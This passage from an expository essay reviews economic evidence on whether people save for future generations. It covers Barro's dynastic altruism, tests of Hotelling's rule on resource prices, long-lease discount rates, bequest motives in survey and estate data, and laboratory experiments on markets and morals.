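But her children care about their own children in the same way, so U₁ is V₁ + βU₂, and so on down the line. Substituting each generation into the one before gives

U₀ = V₀ + βV₁ + β²V₂ + β³V₃ + …

The parent cares directly only about her children, but she acts as if she cared about every later generation, each less than the one before. If β is 0.8, she gives her grandchildren's consumption a weight of 0.64 and that of her descendants ten generations on a weight of about 0.11.

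Barro used the model to study government debt. Suppose the government cuts a woman's taxes by $1,000, borrows the money at 4%, and taxes her heirs to repay it 30 years later, when the debt has grown to $3,243. She had already planned to leave her heirs as much as she wanted them to have, and the tax would leave them $3,243 short. So she saves the $1,000 at 4% and adds it to her bequest, which cancels the effect of the policy. The same thing happens if the government raises pensions at the expense of the young. If all citizens behaved this way, government borrowing couldn't make their descendants poorer, so the state wouldn't need to protect them from it.

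The chain works only where parents leave bequests. Groth shows that, in the long run, they do so only if they discount their children's welfare at a rate lower than the interest rate that would prevail if nobody left bequests. This means they must love their children enough. Parents who expect their children to be much richer than themselves may wish to leave them a debt. The law forbids this, so they leave nothing, and a government that borrows at their children's expense passes on the debt for them. Bequest records can show how many families leave something on purpose.

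### Other people's grandchildren

Groth mentions that the model assumes asexual reproduction to keep family lines separate. Each child has one parent, and dynasties never mix. Daly mocked this assumption in *Chicago School Individualism versus Sexual Reproduction* (1982). Real people have two parents, so a descendant ten generations away has 1,024 ancestors in the present generation, or somewhat fewer if cousins have married. Most of these ancestors are strangers to one another. A woman who saves for that descendant also benefits about a thousand other people with the same interest in the child, and any of them can leave the saving to the others.

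Bernheim and Bagwell (1988), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, reached the strange conclusion that the government can't redistribute between families linked by marriage if the parents give money to their children. Suppose Maria's daughter marries Otto's son, and both Maria and Otto give the couple money. If the government takes $10 from Maria and gives it to Otto, Maria can give the couple $10 less and Otto can give them $10 more, so everyone consumes the same as before. Otto's other children also have parents-in-law who give money, so the government can't redistribute between those families and Maria's, even though they are only linked through Otto.

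In the 1986 working paper of the same title, Bernheim and Bagwell estimated how far these links would spread. They assumed 25 million couples, with an average of two children each, and random links between couples. When they counted links through children and grandchildren, all but about 1,100 couples belonged to a single network. Real people tend to marry their neighbours, but Bernheim and Bagwell thought a few marriages between groups would be enough to connect most of them.

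If everyone in the network gives as Barro assumed, small transfers between any two members have no effect, and even income taxes and prices stop mattering. Bernheim and Bagwell rejected this conclusion. They argued that anyone who does so must also reject some part of Barro's model, because the conclusion follows from the same assumptions. They suspected that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a brother or sister had won it. In the model, people wouldn't care which sibling won, because their parents would adjust their gifts to even things out.

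The same paper gives a reason why the giving might stop. If all the parents in one generation are giving to their shared children, a grandmother's extra dollar doesn't stay with her daughter. The daughter passes some of it on, her in-laws give less, and the dollar gradually spreads across the whole network. The grandmother gives up a full dollar and sees almost no change in how her descendants live, so she keeps it. The argument shows that caring parents can rationally leave nothing, though Bernheim and Bagwell did not offer it as a realistic account of families.

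Defenders of Barro might answer that people understand their own children's finances but not those of a stranger linked to them by six marriages. Abel and Bernheim (1991), in *Fiscal Policy with Impure Intergenerational Altruism*, investigated whether a little friction in each link could remove the absurd results while leaving Barro's approximately true. Bernheim had already found this repair difficult. Even a couple who want to offset a public debt must guess what their children's parents-in-law will do, and those parents-in-law face the same problem with other families. Barro's model may well describe a rich family saving for its children, but it gives little reason to trust parents with the welfare of people living two centuries from now.

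### Saving that nobody does alone

People may also care about future generations in general. Amartya Sen's *On Optimising the Rate of Saving* (1961) and Stephen Marglin's *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963) explained why individual saving might not reflect this concern.

In a simple example, 100 people can each save $1, which will grow to $3 for people living a century from now. Each of them values a dollar in a future person's hands at 10 cents, and a dollar in a living stranger's hands at 5 cents. Someone who saves alone gives up $1 for something worth 30 cents to her, so she doesn't save. But if all 100 save, future people get $300, which is worth $30 to her. She values what everyone gives up at only $5.95, counting her own dollar in full and the other 99 at $4.95. She would therefore vote for a law that made everyone save, though she wouldn't save without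 it. Even if the others were already saving, she would be tempted not to, since saving her own dollar would still be worth only 30 cents to her. Sen called this the isolation paradox. Marglin saw in it a reason for governments to invest more for the future than private savers do.

The argument depends on how much people care about one another. Suppose a woman can leave money to her own children and be sure that they get it. She cares one twentieth as much about her neighbour as about herself, and one twentieth as much about her neighbour's children as about her own. She then already saves as much as she would want everyone to save, and a law that forced everyone to save more would not benefit her. The paradox arises only if people are less partial among future people than among the living.

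Most parents strongly prefer their own children to other people's, so they may care little about the next generation of other families. They are more likely to care about each later generation, because as families intermarry, a woman's descendants become her neighbours' descendants too, and she can no longer leave money to one family without leaving it to the other. Frikk Nesje models this possibility in *Cross-dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, in which people give some weight to the descendants of other families, perhaps because their own may marry into them. Each person's saving then also benefits strangers who care about her descendants, but she leaves this benefit out when she decides how much to save. Nesje concluded that an economist therefore can't work out how much people care about the future from their saving alone.

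## Price records and the saving of resources for later

An owner who follows Hotelling's rule will leave some ore in the ground for later buyers, whether or not she cares about them, if she expects its price, net of extraction cost, to rise as fast as money in the bank would grow. Economists have looked for that rise in price records going back to 1870, and the clearest sign of it so far comes from auctions of very old trees.

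### A century of metal and fuel prices

The early tests used market prices because these are public, while owners rarely reveal their profit on each tonne. Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, collected yearly prices for eight metals and three fuels from 1870, or the earliest year available, to 1978, and adjusted them for inflation. When she fitted a straight line to each series, some lines sloped up and others down. When she fitted a curve, all eleven were U-shaped, though the bend in lead's curve was so slight that it could have been due to chance. All the curves had passed their lowest point and were rising by 1978, and Slade concluded that minerals were becoming scarcer.

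She explains the U shape by combining Hotelling's rule with better technology. Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $90 a tonne to mine, so its owner makes $10 a tonne. The interest rate is 5%, and new machinery cuts the cost of mining by $2 a tonne each year.

| Year | Cost of mining | What the owner clears | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | $10 | $100 |
| 10 | $70 | $16 | $86 |
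| 20 | $50 | $27 | $77 |
| 30 | $30 | $43 | $73 |
| 40 | $10 | $70 | $80 |

The owner's net price rises by 5% a year throughout, as the rule requires, but the market price falls for 29 years before it starts to rise.

Real ores also get poorer as miners use up the best deposits. The average copper ore mined in the United States fell from about 5% metal in 1900 to 0.7% in the 1970s. Copper still became cheaper until about 1940, because earth-moving machines made it possible to strip-mine poor ore, and a process called froth flotation separated the metal-bearing grains cheaply. Slade found no comparable breakthrough after that period, and the declining ore quality pushed costs up.

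Later researchers were less sure that prices had turned. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed their work. Peter Berck and Michael Roberts, with 13 more years of data, found that most of the prices did not tend to return to a U-shaped path after a shock, so a curve fitted to past prices was little use for predicting future ones. Junsoo Lee and two colleagues then allowed for sudden breaks in each series between 1870 and 1990. Between the breaks they found steady trends, more falling than rising, but no pattern common to all eleven commodities. Even the direction of a trend can depend on how economists measure inflation. The price of copper fell between 1870 and 2000 when adjusted with the usual inflation index, but rose when adjusted with an index that Peter Svedberg and John Tilton had corrected for overstating inflation.

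Discoveries also make the test harder to interpret. When prospectors find a large new oilfield, owners everywhere expect less scarcity, and the price drops at once. In 1987 the US Geological Survey put the chance that at least 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed at no more than 5%. Livernois calculated that the world had pumped 478 billion barrels since 1988 and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. Some of that oil lay in fields already known in 1987, so the figures don't measure the error exactly, but the Survey had plainly not expected so much.

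Livernois simulated a market that obeyed Hotelling's rule for 100 periods, with falling costs, four surprise increases in reserves and some random noise. An economist who looked at only the first 50 or 60 periods would see almost no sign of the rule. Actual price records that don't fit the rule therefore don't refute it, but price records can't do much to support it either. If owners can follow the rule while prices fall, jump or wander for decades, we can't tell from a price series alone whether they are following it.

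### What owners clear

A better test would follow the owner's net price. Robert Cairns estimated that scarcity accounted for at most 5% of the value of Canadian nickel when known reserves were about 70 times yearly output. Scott Farrow obtained confidential monthly records from an underground mine for 1975 to 1981. Under the rule, the owner's net price should have grown at a plausible interest rate, but Farrow estimated a negative rate. Denise Young's data on 14 Canadian copper mines did not fit the rule either. When Slade and Henry Thille retested those mines in 1997 and allowed for the riskiness of copper, they could no longer reject the rule, but they warned that their test was too weak to confirm it.

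Hotelling's rule did best with old-growth timber. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, logging firms bid at public auctions for the right to cut forests several hundred years old, which nobody can regrow on any commercial timescale. A firm's bid is roughly what the standing timber is worth after the cost of cutting it, so Livernois, Thille and Xianqiang Zhang didn't have to estimate the net price. They also didn't have to account for new discoveries, one of the main sources of confusion in the mineral records, because nobody was going to find another ancient forest. They found that the bids fitted a version of the rule with an interest rate of 8.6%, but the bids varied so much that the test might have missed a failure.

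Hotelling's rule also implies a value for oil still in the ground. If an owner earns $30 a barrel after costs today, and waiting is as profitable as selling, each barrel in her field should be worth $30, whenever she pumps it. In 1985 Merton Miller and Charles Upton found values close to this in the share prices of American oil companies, but their estimate fell to about half the net price when they used newer data. Morris Adelman found a similar figure in sales of oil reserves and declared the rule "thoroughly discredited".

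Part of the trouble may be that an owner can't take oil out of a well at any rate she likes. Pressure in the reservoir limits how fast oil can come out, and it falls as the oil leaves. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that production from existing Texas wells did not respond to the oil price, while drilling responded strongly, using data that, according to PBS, covered 1990 to 2007. The owner's main choice is therefore when to drill, and the paper derives a modified Hotelling rule for that choice. On this account, an owner who pumps at full rate while the price is low may still be looking ahead. The Texas pattern may not hold everywhere, since *Is hotelling's rule relevant to domestic oil production?* (Black and Lafrance) studied seven Montana fields and strongly rejected the idea that output from established fields does not respond to the price.

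Reviewers have mostly agreed that Hotelling's rule describes real markets poorly. Krautkraemer (1998), in *Nonrenewable Resource Scarcity*, found the data often inconsistent with it and pointed to exploration, ore quality, technology and investment as stronger influences. Livernois thought scarcity might have been the least important influence on prices so far. According to CNRS's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics*, Roberto Ferreira da Cunha and Antoine Missemer studied Hotelling's drafts and letters and concluded that he devised the rule for abstract assets and never meant it for actual mines.

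The failure of the Hotelling rule matters for later generations because a common argument for optimism is that a growing shortage will raise a resource's price early enough for people to save it or find a substitute. Kronenberg (2008), in *Should We Worry About the Failure of the Hotelling Rule?*, pointed out that this argument holds only if prices reflect scarcity, and so only if they follow the rule.

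### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether resources would become more expensive. Simon let his opponents pick any resources and any future date. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose 1990 and $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. All five metals became cheaper and Ehrlich owed $576.07, as Donella Meadows recounted.

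Simon had some luck with the dates. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, but nickel and chromium ended only slightly cheaper, and both would have become more expensive if the bet had finished a year earlier, according to Our World in Data. The blog Steamthing (2006) priced the same basket in 1955, using slightly later figures for two of the metals, and got $643 in 1980 dollars. Ehrlich would have won a bet that ran from 1955 to 1980 by about $357. He would have lost one that ran from 1955 to 2005, though by much less than he actually did. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data tested the bet over other decades since 1900 and found that each man would have won some of them. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that the prices of the five metals changed surprisingly little over the whole period from 1900 to 2022.

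The bet is better evidence about scarcity than about saving. Buyers in 1990 got cheap metal, but not because anyone had saved it for them. An investor who stored Ehrlich's basket of metals in 1980 would have lost more than half her money by 1990, not counting the interest she could have earned elsewhere.

### Homes that outlast their buyers

House prices show more clearly how people value the distant future. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or pay in advance for a lease of 99 to 999 years, which she can resell at any time. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, reasoned that if a freehold and a leasehold home are otherwise identical, the difference in price must be today's value of the home after the lease runs out. They used records of home sales in Britain from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013,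 and adjusted for differences in location and structure.

The difference depends on the discount rate, r, and on how fast buyers expect rents to grow, g. The share of a freehold's value that comes from the years after a lease of T years has ended is

((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))ᵀ

Buyers pay noticeably more for freeholds than for 100-year leases. Giglio and his colleagues inferred that buyers discount payments more than a century away at just under 2.6% a year, according to NBER's *Discount Rates for the Very Long Run* (2014). At that rate, $100 due in 100 years is worth about $7.70 now. If rents grow by 0.5% a year, those due after the first century make up about 13% of a freehold's value, or some $63,000 on a $500,000 home. If buyers discounted at 5%, the share would be only about 1%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease. A follow-up study, *Climate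 Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, found that buyers discount nearer payments at much higher rates.

Even a selfish buyer who plans to move in ten years will pay extra for a freehold if she expects the next buyer to do the same, just as selfish owners of an oilfield could each keep some oil to sell on. Some buyers may well want to leave the house to their great-grandchildren, but they would pay the same price as selfish buyers, so we can't tell from sales records whether ordinary households care about people a century from now.

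The low discount rate also comes from an asset that its owner can sell. A landowner who spends $7 to protect her own house from a flood in the next century can recover the money when she sells the house, but she can't recover money she spends protecting other people's houses.

### Fish with owners

Ownership may still protect a resource better than open access, where rivals can take whatever a fisher spares. Under catch shares, officials limit the year's total catch and give each fisher a share of it. Costello and Gaines explain in *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries?* that fishers can trade these shares. Suppose a fisher holds 1% of a 10,000-tonne quota. If the stock recovers and officials raise the quota to 20,000 tonnes, her catch doubles from 100 to 200 tonnes, and the market value of her share probably rises too.

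Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared fisheries around the world with and without catch shares, counting a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum. According to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*, their records covered more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, and those with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Fisheries did better the longer they had used catch shares.

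KUCB's *Catch shares might save fisheries* (2008) reported that only about 1% of the fisheries had catch shares. Governments did not choose those fisheries at random, and may have introduced shares where the fishery was already well run. The study also measured catches rather than the number of fish in the sea. A catch can fall because the fish have gone, or because officials have cut the quota to let them recover.

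A catch-share system also combines private ownership with an official limit on the total catch. The limit may explain part of any success, since it would protect next century's fish even if nobody could sell a share. Without a limit, an owner might still profit by fishing a stock to extinction, as Clark's calculation showed for whales.

### Adding up a nation's wealth

National wealth accounts show whether a country replaces the resources it uses with other assets, broadly as Hartwick's rule prescribes. In *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024*, the World Bank adds up a country's factories and roads, its forests, fish and minerals, the skills of its workforce, and its net foreign assets. If a country pumps $10 billion of oil and builds $6 billion worth of ports with the money, its wealth falls by $4 billion, other things being equal. Onder and Van Rompaey (2024) explain that as long as real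 wealth per person does not decline, future generations should have at least the same opportunities as the present one.

Most countries in the earlier editions passed this test. But in the 2018 edition, which covered 141 countries from 1995 to 2014, wealth per person declined or stagnated in more than two dozen, according to tralac's *World Bank report finds rise in global wealth, but inequality persists*. Gains in other kinds of wealth can also hide the loss of nature. The next edition showed that forest wealth per person fell by 8% in low- and middle-income countries between 1995 and 2018, as Global Reinsurance reported, while global wealth grew.

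Adding all assets into one total assumes that a new port can make up for a lost forest, which Daly and Solow disagreed about. The World Bank now accepts that this assumption is less valid than it once seemed, because nothing can replace fertile land or clean water. The 2024 edition includes experimental estimates that treat substitution as limited, but the Bank wants more research before it changes the main accounts.

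The accounts also value a mineral by what it can earn. A climate policy that made coal unsaleable would therefore count as a loss of wealth for the country that owns the coal, even if its future citizens were better off with the coal left underground.

### Resources and people without a price

The price of coal covers the cost of mining and whatever the mine's owner can charge for scarcity. Without a tax or a limit on emissions, it leaves out the climate damage from burning coal, because nobody owns the atmosphere and can charge for its use. Coal can therefore be cheap and plentiful while the atmosphere's capacity to absorb the emissions safely runs out. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, observed that people have dealt well with shortages when they get a signal of scarcity, but that these signals may be inadequate for environmental resources, which markets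 generally don't trade.

Even an owner who plans ahead saves resources only for people who will be able to pay her. Someone born in 2130 may want to see a living coral reef, but if no owner can charge them for the visit, their wish gives nobody today a financial reason to keep the reef alive.

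## Family records and bequests to descendants

A parent, unlike a mine owner, may save for people who will never pay her. Economists have tested Barro's model of such parents against household surveys, estate files and tax records. Parents do give, and many intend to leave a bequest, but how much they give depends only loosely on their heirs' needs.

### Moving a dollar from child to parent

If a parent and her grown-up child shared money as the model assumes, each household's consumption would depend on what the whole family had, not on who held it. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff tested this in *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (1992), using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that lets researchers match parents with their adult children. They found that who held the resources made a large difference. The paper's 1989 version reports the same result for rich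 parents with poor children, the families in which one would most expect sharing. Relatives' resources had at most a modest effect on what a household consumed.

A parent can care about her child and still give nothing, perhaps because the child is already comfortable. The three economists therefore studied parents who were giving money, for whom the model makes an exact prediction. McGarry (2000), in *Testing Parental Altruism*, illustrates it with a parent who has $200 and a child who has $50. The parent gives $50, leaving her with $150 and the child with $100, the division she likes best. If $1 of income then moves from the child to the parent, the model predicts that she will give $51 to restore that division.

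Altonji and his colleagues estimated in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997) that the gift would rise by less than 13 cents. Their method allowed for uncertain future income, children who can't borrow, and differences in generosity between families. If parents responded as weakly to Barro's tax cut, their heirs would bear more than 87% of the debt.

McGarry thought the test was too strict, because a bad year for a child often makes the parent expect more bad years. Suppose a parent has $200 to cover two years, her child earns $50 in each, and she wants both of them to have the same amount every year. She gives $25 a year, which leaves each of them with $75. Now suppose $4 of this year's income moves from the child to the parent. If she expects the child to earn $50 again next year, she gives $29 now, the full $4 increase that the test requires. If she expects the child to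 earn only $46 next year as well, the family has $296 for the two years, or $74 per person per year, and she gives $28 now. Her gift has risen by only 75 cents for each dollar moved, although she cares about her child exactly as the model assumes.

The objection is fair, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the parent in this example expected the lower earnings to last for decades, her response would fall towards 50 cents. It would fall to 13 cents only if she wanted her child to consume almost seven times as much as she did. Altonji and his colleagues had also tried to hold children's long-run income constant, though McGarry doubted they could do so fully.

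McGarry's own data suggest that parents act more like occasional insurers, giving more when a child's income is temporarily low. In each of two years of the Health and Retirement Survey, about 13% of children received money from their parents, but only 5.5% received it in both years. Such help is still common. According to the Federal Reserve, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had help with an expense from someone outside their household in 2025, most often with phone bills, general expenses or housing.

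### Equal shares for unequal children

Parents might be waiting until they die to even out their children's wealth, since by then they know how each child's life has gone. Suppose a widow has $300,000 to leave to two daughters, a surgeon and a cleaner. If she cares equally about both, she should leave most or all of it to the cleaner, to whom each dollar matters more.

Wilhelm (1996), in *Bequest Behavior and the Effect of Heirs' Earnings*, looked for this pattern in American estate tax returns and found little support for it. Most parents divide their estates equally. In Swedish estate records, *Estate Division* found unequal bequests between children in only 3% of cases, which is low by international standards. Few Swedes depart from the legal default, and *Unfree Wills* (Brülhart and Soler, 2026) reports that only 22% of Swedish estates between 2001 and 2005 had a will. The American evidence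 is more informative because American parents can divide their property among their children as they like.

Parents who leave equal shares may still care about their children's different needs. Many may fear that unequal shares would start a quarrel, or that a richer child would take a smaller share as a sign of less love. Rich American parents also tend to make equal gifts during their lifetimes, and they give much less than they could free of tax. If parents won't favour the needier of two children they have known for fifty years, it is hard to believe that they adjust their saving to the needs of great-grandchildren they will never meet.

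### Why people leave money

Economists distinguish four main reasons why an old person might die with money left over, and each should leave different traces in the records.

| Reason | Who should get more | Who should spend less in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The poorer child | Parents, especially of poor children |
| Exchange | The child who helps | Parents who want their children's attention |
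| Accident | Whoever the law or custom favours | Nobody in particular |
| A wish to leave wealth | Anyone, including a charity | People with the wish, whether or not they have children |

In *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985), Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers concluded that bequests are often a form of exchange, which people use to pay for services. In their model, a parent keeps her wealth in a form she can bequeath, such as a house, and lets her children know that their shares depend on how they treat her. The threat is more credible if she has at least two possible heirs. Later studies of whether children give more attention to parents who have more to leave had mixed results in the United States and Japan. Brülhart and Soler nevertheless consider the evidence for exchange strong, and stronger than the evidence for altruism.

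Wills that divide an estate equally among children also seem to contradict the theory that parents leave bequests in exchange for care, though a parent whose threat to disinherit a child works never has to carry it out in the will. Even if such exchanges are common, they don't help the unborn, who can't visit an elderly relative or drive her to the doctor.

People can leave bequests without intending to. A 75-year-old with savings doesn't know whether she will live to 80 or 100, so she spends cautiously, and if she dies at 80 her heirs get the rest. In the 1980s the economist Michael Hurd assumed that only people with children wanted to leave bequests. He found that those with children ran down their wealth faster than those without, which suggested that most bequests were accidental.

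Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, dropped Hurd's assumption. They studied single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over, and inferred from each household's spending whether it was holding money back, after allowing for wealth, income and the risk of death. They estimated that about three quarters had a bequest motive, and that those people spent about 25% less on average. When they applied Hurd's assumption to the same data, the effect on spending shrank to 0.2%.

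By their estimates, about $78 of every $100 these people owned would go to heirs. The owners would leave roughly $41 of that deliberately, and the other $37 only because they died before spending it. Heirs would lose much of the accidental part if old people put their savings into annuities, which pay an income for life and usually stop at death.

The deliberate part doesn't look much like care for descendants either. People with children had a 79% chance of having a bequest motive, compared with 63% for people without children. The children's finances made no statistically significant difference. Neither did having a child within ten miles, which might matter if parents were paying for care. Kopczuk and Lupton thought most people wanted to leave wealth for their own satisfaction. They acknowledged that their method can't separate this wish from a desire to hold wealth for status, or fully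 from saving for medical bills. But people with private health insurance, who had less to fear from such bills, were no less likely to hold money back.

The desire to leave a bequest greatly changed the spending of people with more than $100,000, but had almost no effect on those with less than $25,000, who needed the money themselves. Poor parents may want to leave something to their children just as much as rich parents do, but have nothing left to give when they die.

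### Who inherits, and how much

The Federal Reserve surveys American families' finances every three years and published its latest results in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). In 2025 the median net worth was $504,000 for households headed by someone 75 or older and $33,000 for those headed by someone under 35, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Much of the older households' wealth will pass down within families, but very unevenly. The median family in the bottom quarter by wealth had $1,700, and the median family in the top tenth had about $4.94 million, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. These figures measure what people own now, some of which the old will spend before they die.

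Figures for inheritances themselves are rougher. Beren (2026), in *Only 30% of Americans Ever Receive an Inheritance*, puts the usual age of heirs at 58. Tiarsmith (2026), in *The Average Inheriting Family Will Receive $515,000*, reports analysts' forecast for the $36 trillion that baby boomers will leave and says that most millennials will get nothing. Both are press articles, and the $515,000 average is a poor guide to what a typical heir will receive because a few enormous estates raise it.

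Tax records point to much smaller sums for most people. Taşar and Voorheis followed American adults before and after a parent's death and found that their investment income rose by about $300 a year, or 45%. At a 3% return, about $10,000 in savings would produce that much income. The average inheritance is probably larger, because a house the heir lives in or money used to pay off debt produces no investment income.

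In the probate records studied in *Leaving Legacies and Liabilities* (2024), up to a third of people died owing more than they owned. The Gini index of wealth at death, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything, was at or near one.

Differences in how heirs use their inheritances widen the gap. In Sweden, wealthy heirs tend to live on the returns and keep the inheritance intact, while others gradually spend it. A modest bequest may therefore be gone before the heir's children can inherit any of it. This would matter more if, under automation, income came mainly from owning capital.

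Economists have also argued about what share of wealth is inherited. In the 1980s, Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers attributed as much as 46% of American household wealth to bequests, and Franco Modigliani replied that 17% was more accurate. They disagreed partly about whether to count later gains on an inheritance as inherited wealth.

### Future people outside the family

Bequests most obviously fail to reach the descendants of the poor. A child born in 2060 to a family in the bottom quarter will depend on wages, public services or somebody else's generosity, however much her grandparents cared about her.

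People leave little to strangers' descendants, and a child in Niger gains almost nothing from the savings of families in Stockholm. Brülhart and Soler report that Swedes with close family leave about 1% of their estates to more distant relatives, friends and charities combined. Laws also keep wealth in the family. In 45 of the 64 countries whose rules researchers have compared, people can't freely decide who gets their property, usually because close relatives have a right to part of it.

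Switzerland relaxed its inheritance rules in 2023, cutting the minimum share for children by a third and abolishing the one for surviving parents. Brülhart and Soler studied 16,887 wills made with a free online tool. On average, the part of the estate that people could leave to anyone rose from 39% to 58%. People used most of this new freedom to benefit spouses and partners, but about a third of it to benefit nonrelatives and charities. Charities pay for the tool, which encourages users to consider leaving them money, so its users may be more generous to outsiders than most people. But the encouragement stayed the same throughout, so it can't easily explain the change. Some people evidently want to leave more to outsiders than the law allows, though a bequest to a friend or a local hospital may do little for anyone abroad or a century from now.

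Even for rich families, the records contain very little information about descendants not yet born. The surveys match parents with grown-up children, and the heirs in estate files were mostly alive while their parents were still saving. Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that having grandchildren raised the chance of a bequest motive by about 25 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If a woman leaves money to her 58-year-old daughter today, any benefit to a descendant born in 2130 depends on what the daughter and the next two or three generations do with it. The surveys have not run long enough to show what such families usually do.

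## Laboratory experiments on trades that harm outsiders

Wills and family surveys reveal little about what people would give up for an outsider they will never meet. Economists can test this directly in a laboratory by offering people money for a deal that harms an outsider. In *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), the outsider was a mouse.

### Ten euros or a mouse

The researchers ran the experiment in Bonn in May 2012 with 787 participants, who first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Some participants then chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes a third group that traded in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013)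 explains that the mice were left over from other research and would all have died without the experiment. The researchers bought every mouse that a participant saved.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) report in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that 57 of the 124 people who chose alone (46%) took the €10, while 26 of the 36 sellers in the pairs (72%) were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, gives a figure of about 76% for the larger market. Prices in that market also fell over time, which Falk and Szech took as a further sign of moral decay. The setting made little difference when people traded goods with no moral side.

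Falk and Szech suggested that traders can share the guilt, see others doing the same, and think about profit instead of the mouse. In a market with many traders, each can also say that someone else will sell if she doesn't.

### More chances to give in

The people who chose alone decided once, while the traders played ten rounds, of which one, drawn at random, took effect. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price she accepted or offered in any round, so a seller who protected the mouse nine times and gave in once counted as willing to let it die. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that a deal in any one round had only a 10% chance of taking effect, and that two people shared responsibility for it.

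Breyer and Weimann preferred to compare the share of mice that died, which was similar in the two settings: 45.9% for people alone and 47.7% for pairs. But both people in a pair must agree to a trade. Falk and Szech argued that if people in pairs had behaved as they did alone, both would have accepted €10 in only about 21% of pairs (46% of 46%). Breyer and Weimann replied that someone who would accept €4 can also strike a deal with someone who wants €15, so more than 21% of pairs could agree without anyone's morals changing. They were right about that, but it means the death count is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest price each person would have accepted.

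They also thought Falk and Szech had reversed the labels. They argued that someone choosing alone faces a fixed price, like a shopper deciding whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate, while haggling over a fixed sum is more like wage bargaining. Ziegler and colleagues disagree because a person deciding alone doesn't compete with anyone.

Bartling and colleagues separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. In place of the mouse, they used a donation of 60 Swiss francs that would pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Participants could receive up to 20 francs for themselves if they let the researchers cancel it. Some decided alone and others bargained, either once or ten times. The table shows the share willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

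| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The original experiment compared the top left of this table with the bottom right. When the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no clear difference. Classifying people by their lowest price explains only part of the increase over ten rounds, since 57% were still willing in both settings when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price. About 60% of the people deciding alone over ten rounds changed their price at least once, and most of them dropped to 10 francs or less at some point, but behaviour didn't get steadily worse from round to round. Bartling and colleagues suggested that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. They added that markets might still erode morals in other ways.

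### When someone else would trade anyway

Falling prices are weak evidence of moral decay. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (2019), Sutter, Huber and colleagues had 640 students trade in groups of ten. Each deal divided €21.40 between a buyer and a seller, and in half the markets it also cancelled a donation of the same amount for measles vaccines. Students made nearly every possible trade when nobody else was harmed, but fewer when a trade cancelled a donation. Prices depended mainly on whether there were more buyers or more sellers. Falk and Szech's market had two more sellers than buyers, so competition among sellers alone could have lowered its prices.

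In all these markets, each person could make only one trade per round, so a trader who refused could often prevent some harm. Ziegler and colleagues also used cancelled vaccine donations, but in one version of their market any single trader could supply or buy everything on offer, so someone who refused could expect others to make the same deals. In that version, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did relatively large harm, compared with 16% when each person could trade only once. Allowing more trades did not by itself raise the figure that far. It was 32% when everyone could make three trades but nobody could replace all the others.

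A few ruthless traders could have caused the extra harm by themselves, so Ziegler and colleagues also ran the open market with only people of moderate moral concern, and the harm was just as great. Participants in every version considered the trades about equally inappropriate, which suggests they knew they were breaking their own standards. A shopper choosing cheap chicken may reason similarly, since her refusal would reduce total demand only slightly.

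Ziegler and colleagues also found some loss of moral concern in the one-trade market after allowing for repetition. Bartling and colleagues did not, so the original dispute remains open. There is stronger evidence that people do more harm when they think they are replaceable.

People in markets can also choose to avoid harming outsiders. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2013), Bartling and Weber let sellers offer fair products alongside ones that hurt a third party, and found that responsible behaviour mostly survived stronger competition between sellers. In the 2015 version, written with Lan Yao, Swiss participants made the fair choice 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding alone, though the gap was not statistically significant in every analysis. In another experiment, Sutter and other economists found that the threat of a fine improved behaviour both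 in a market and in individual decisions.

### One question, 45 experiments

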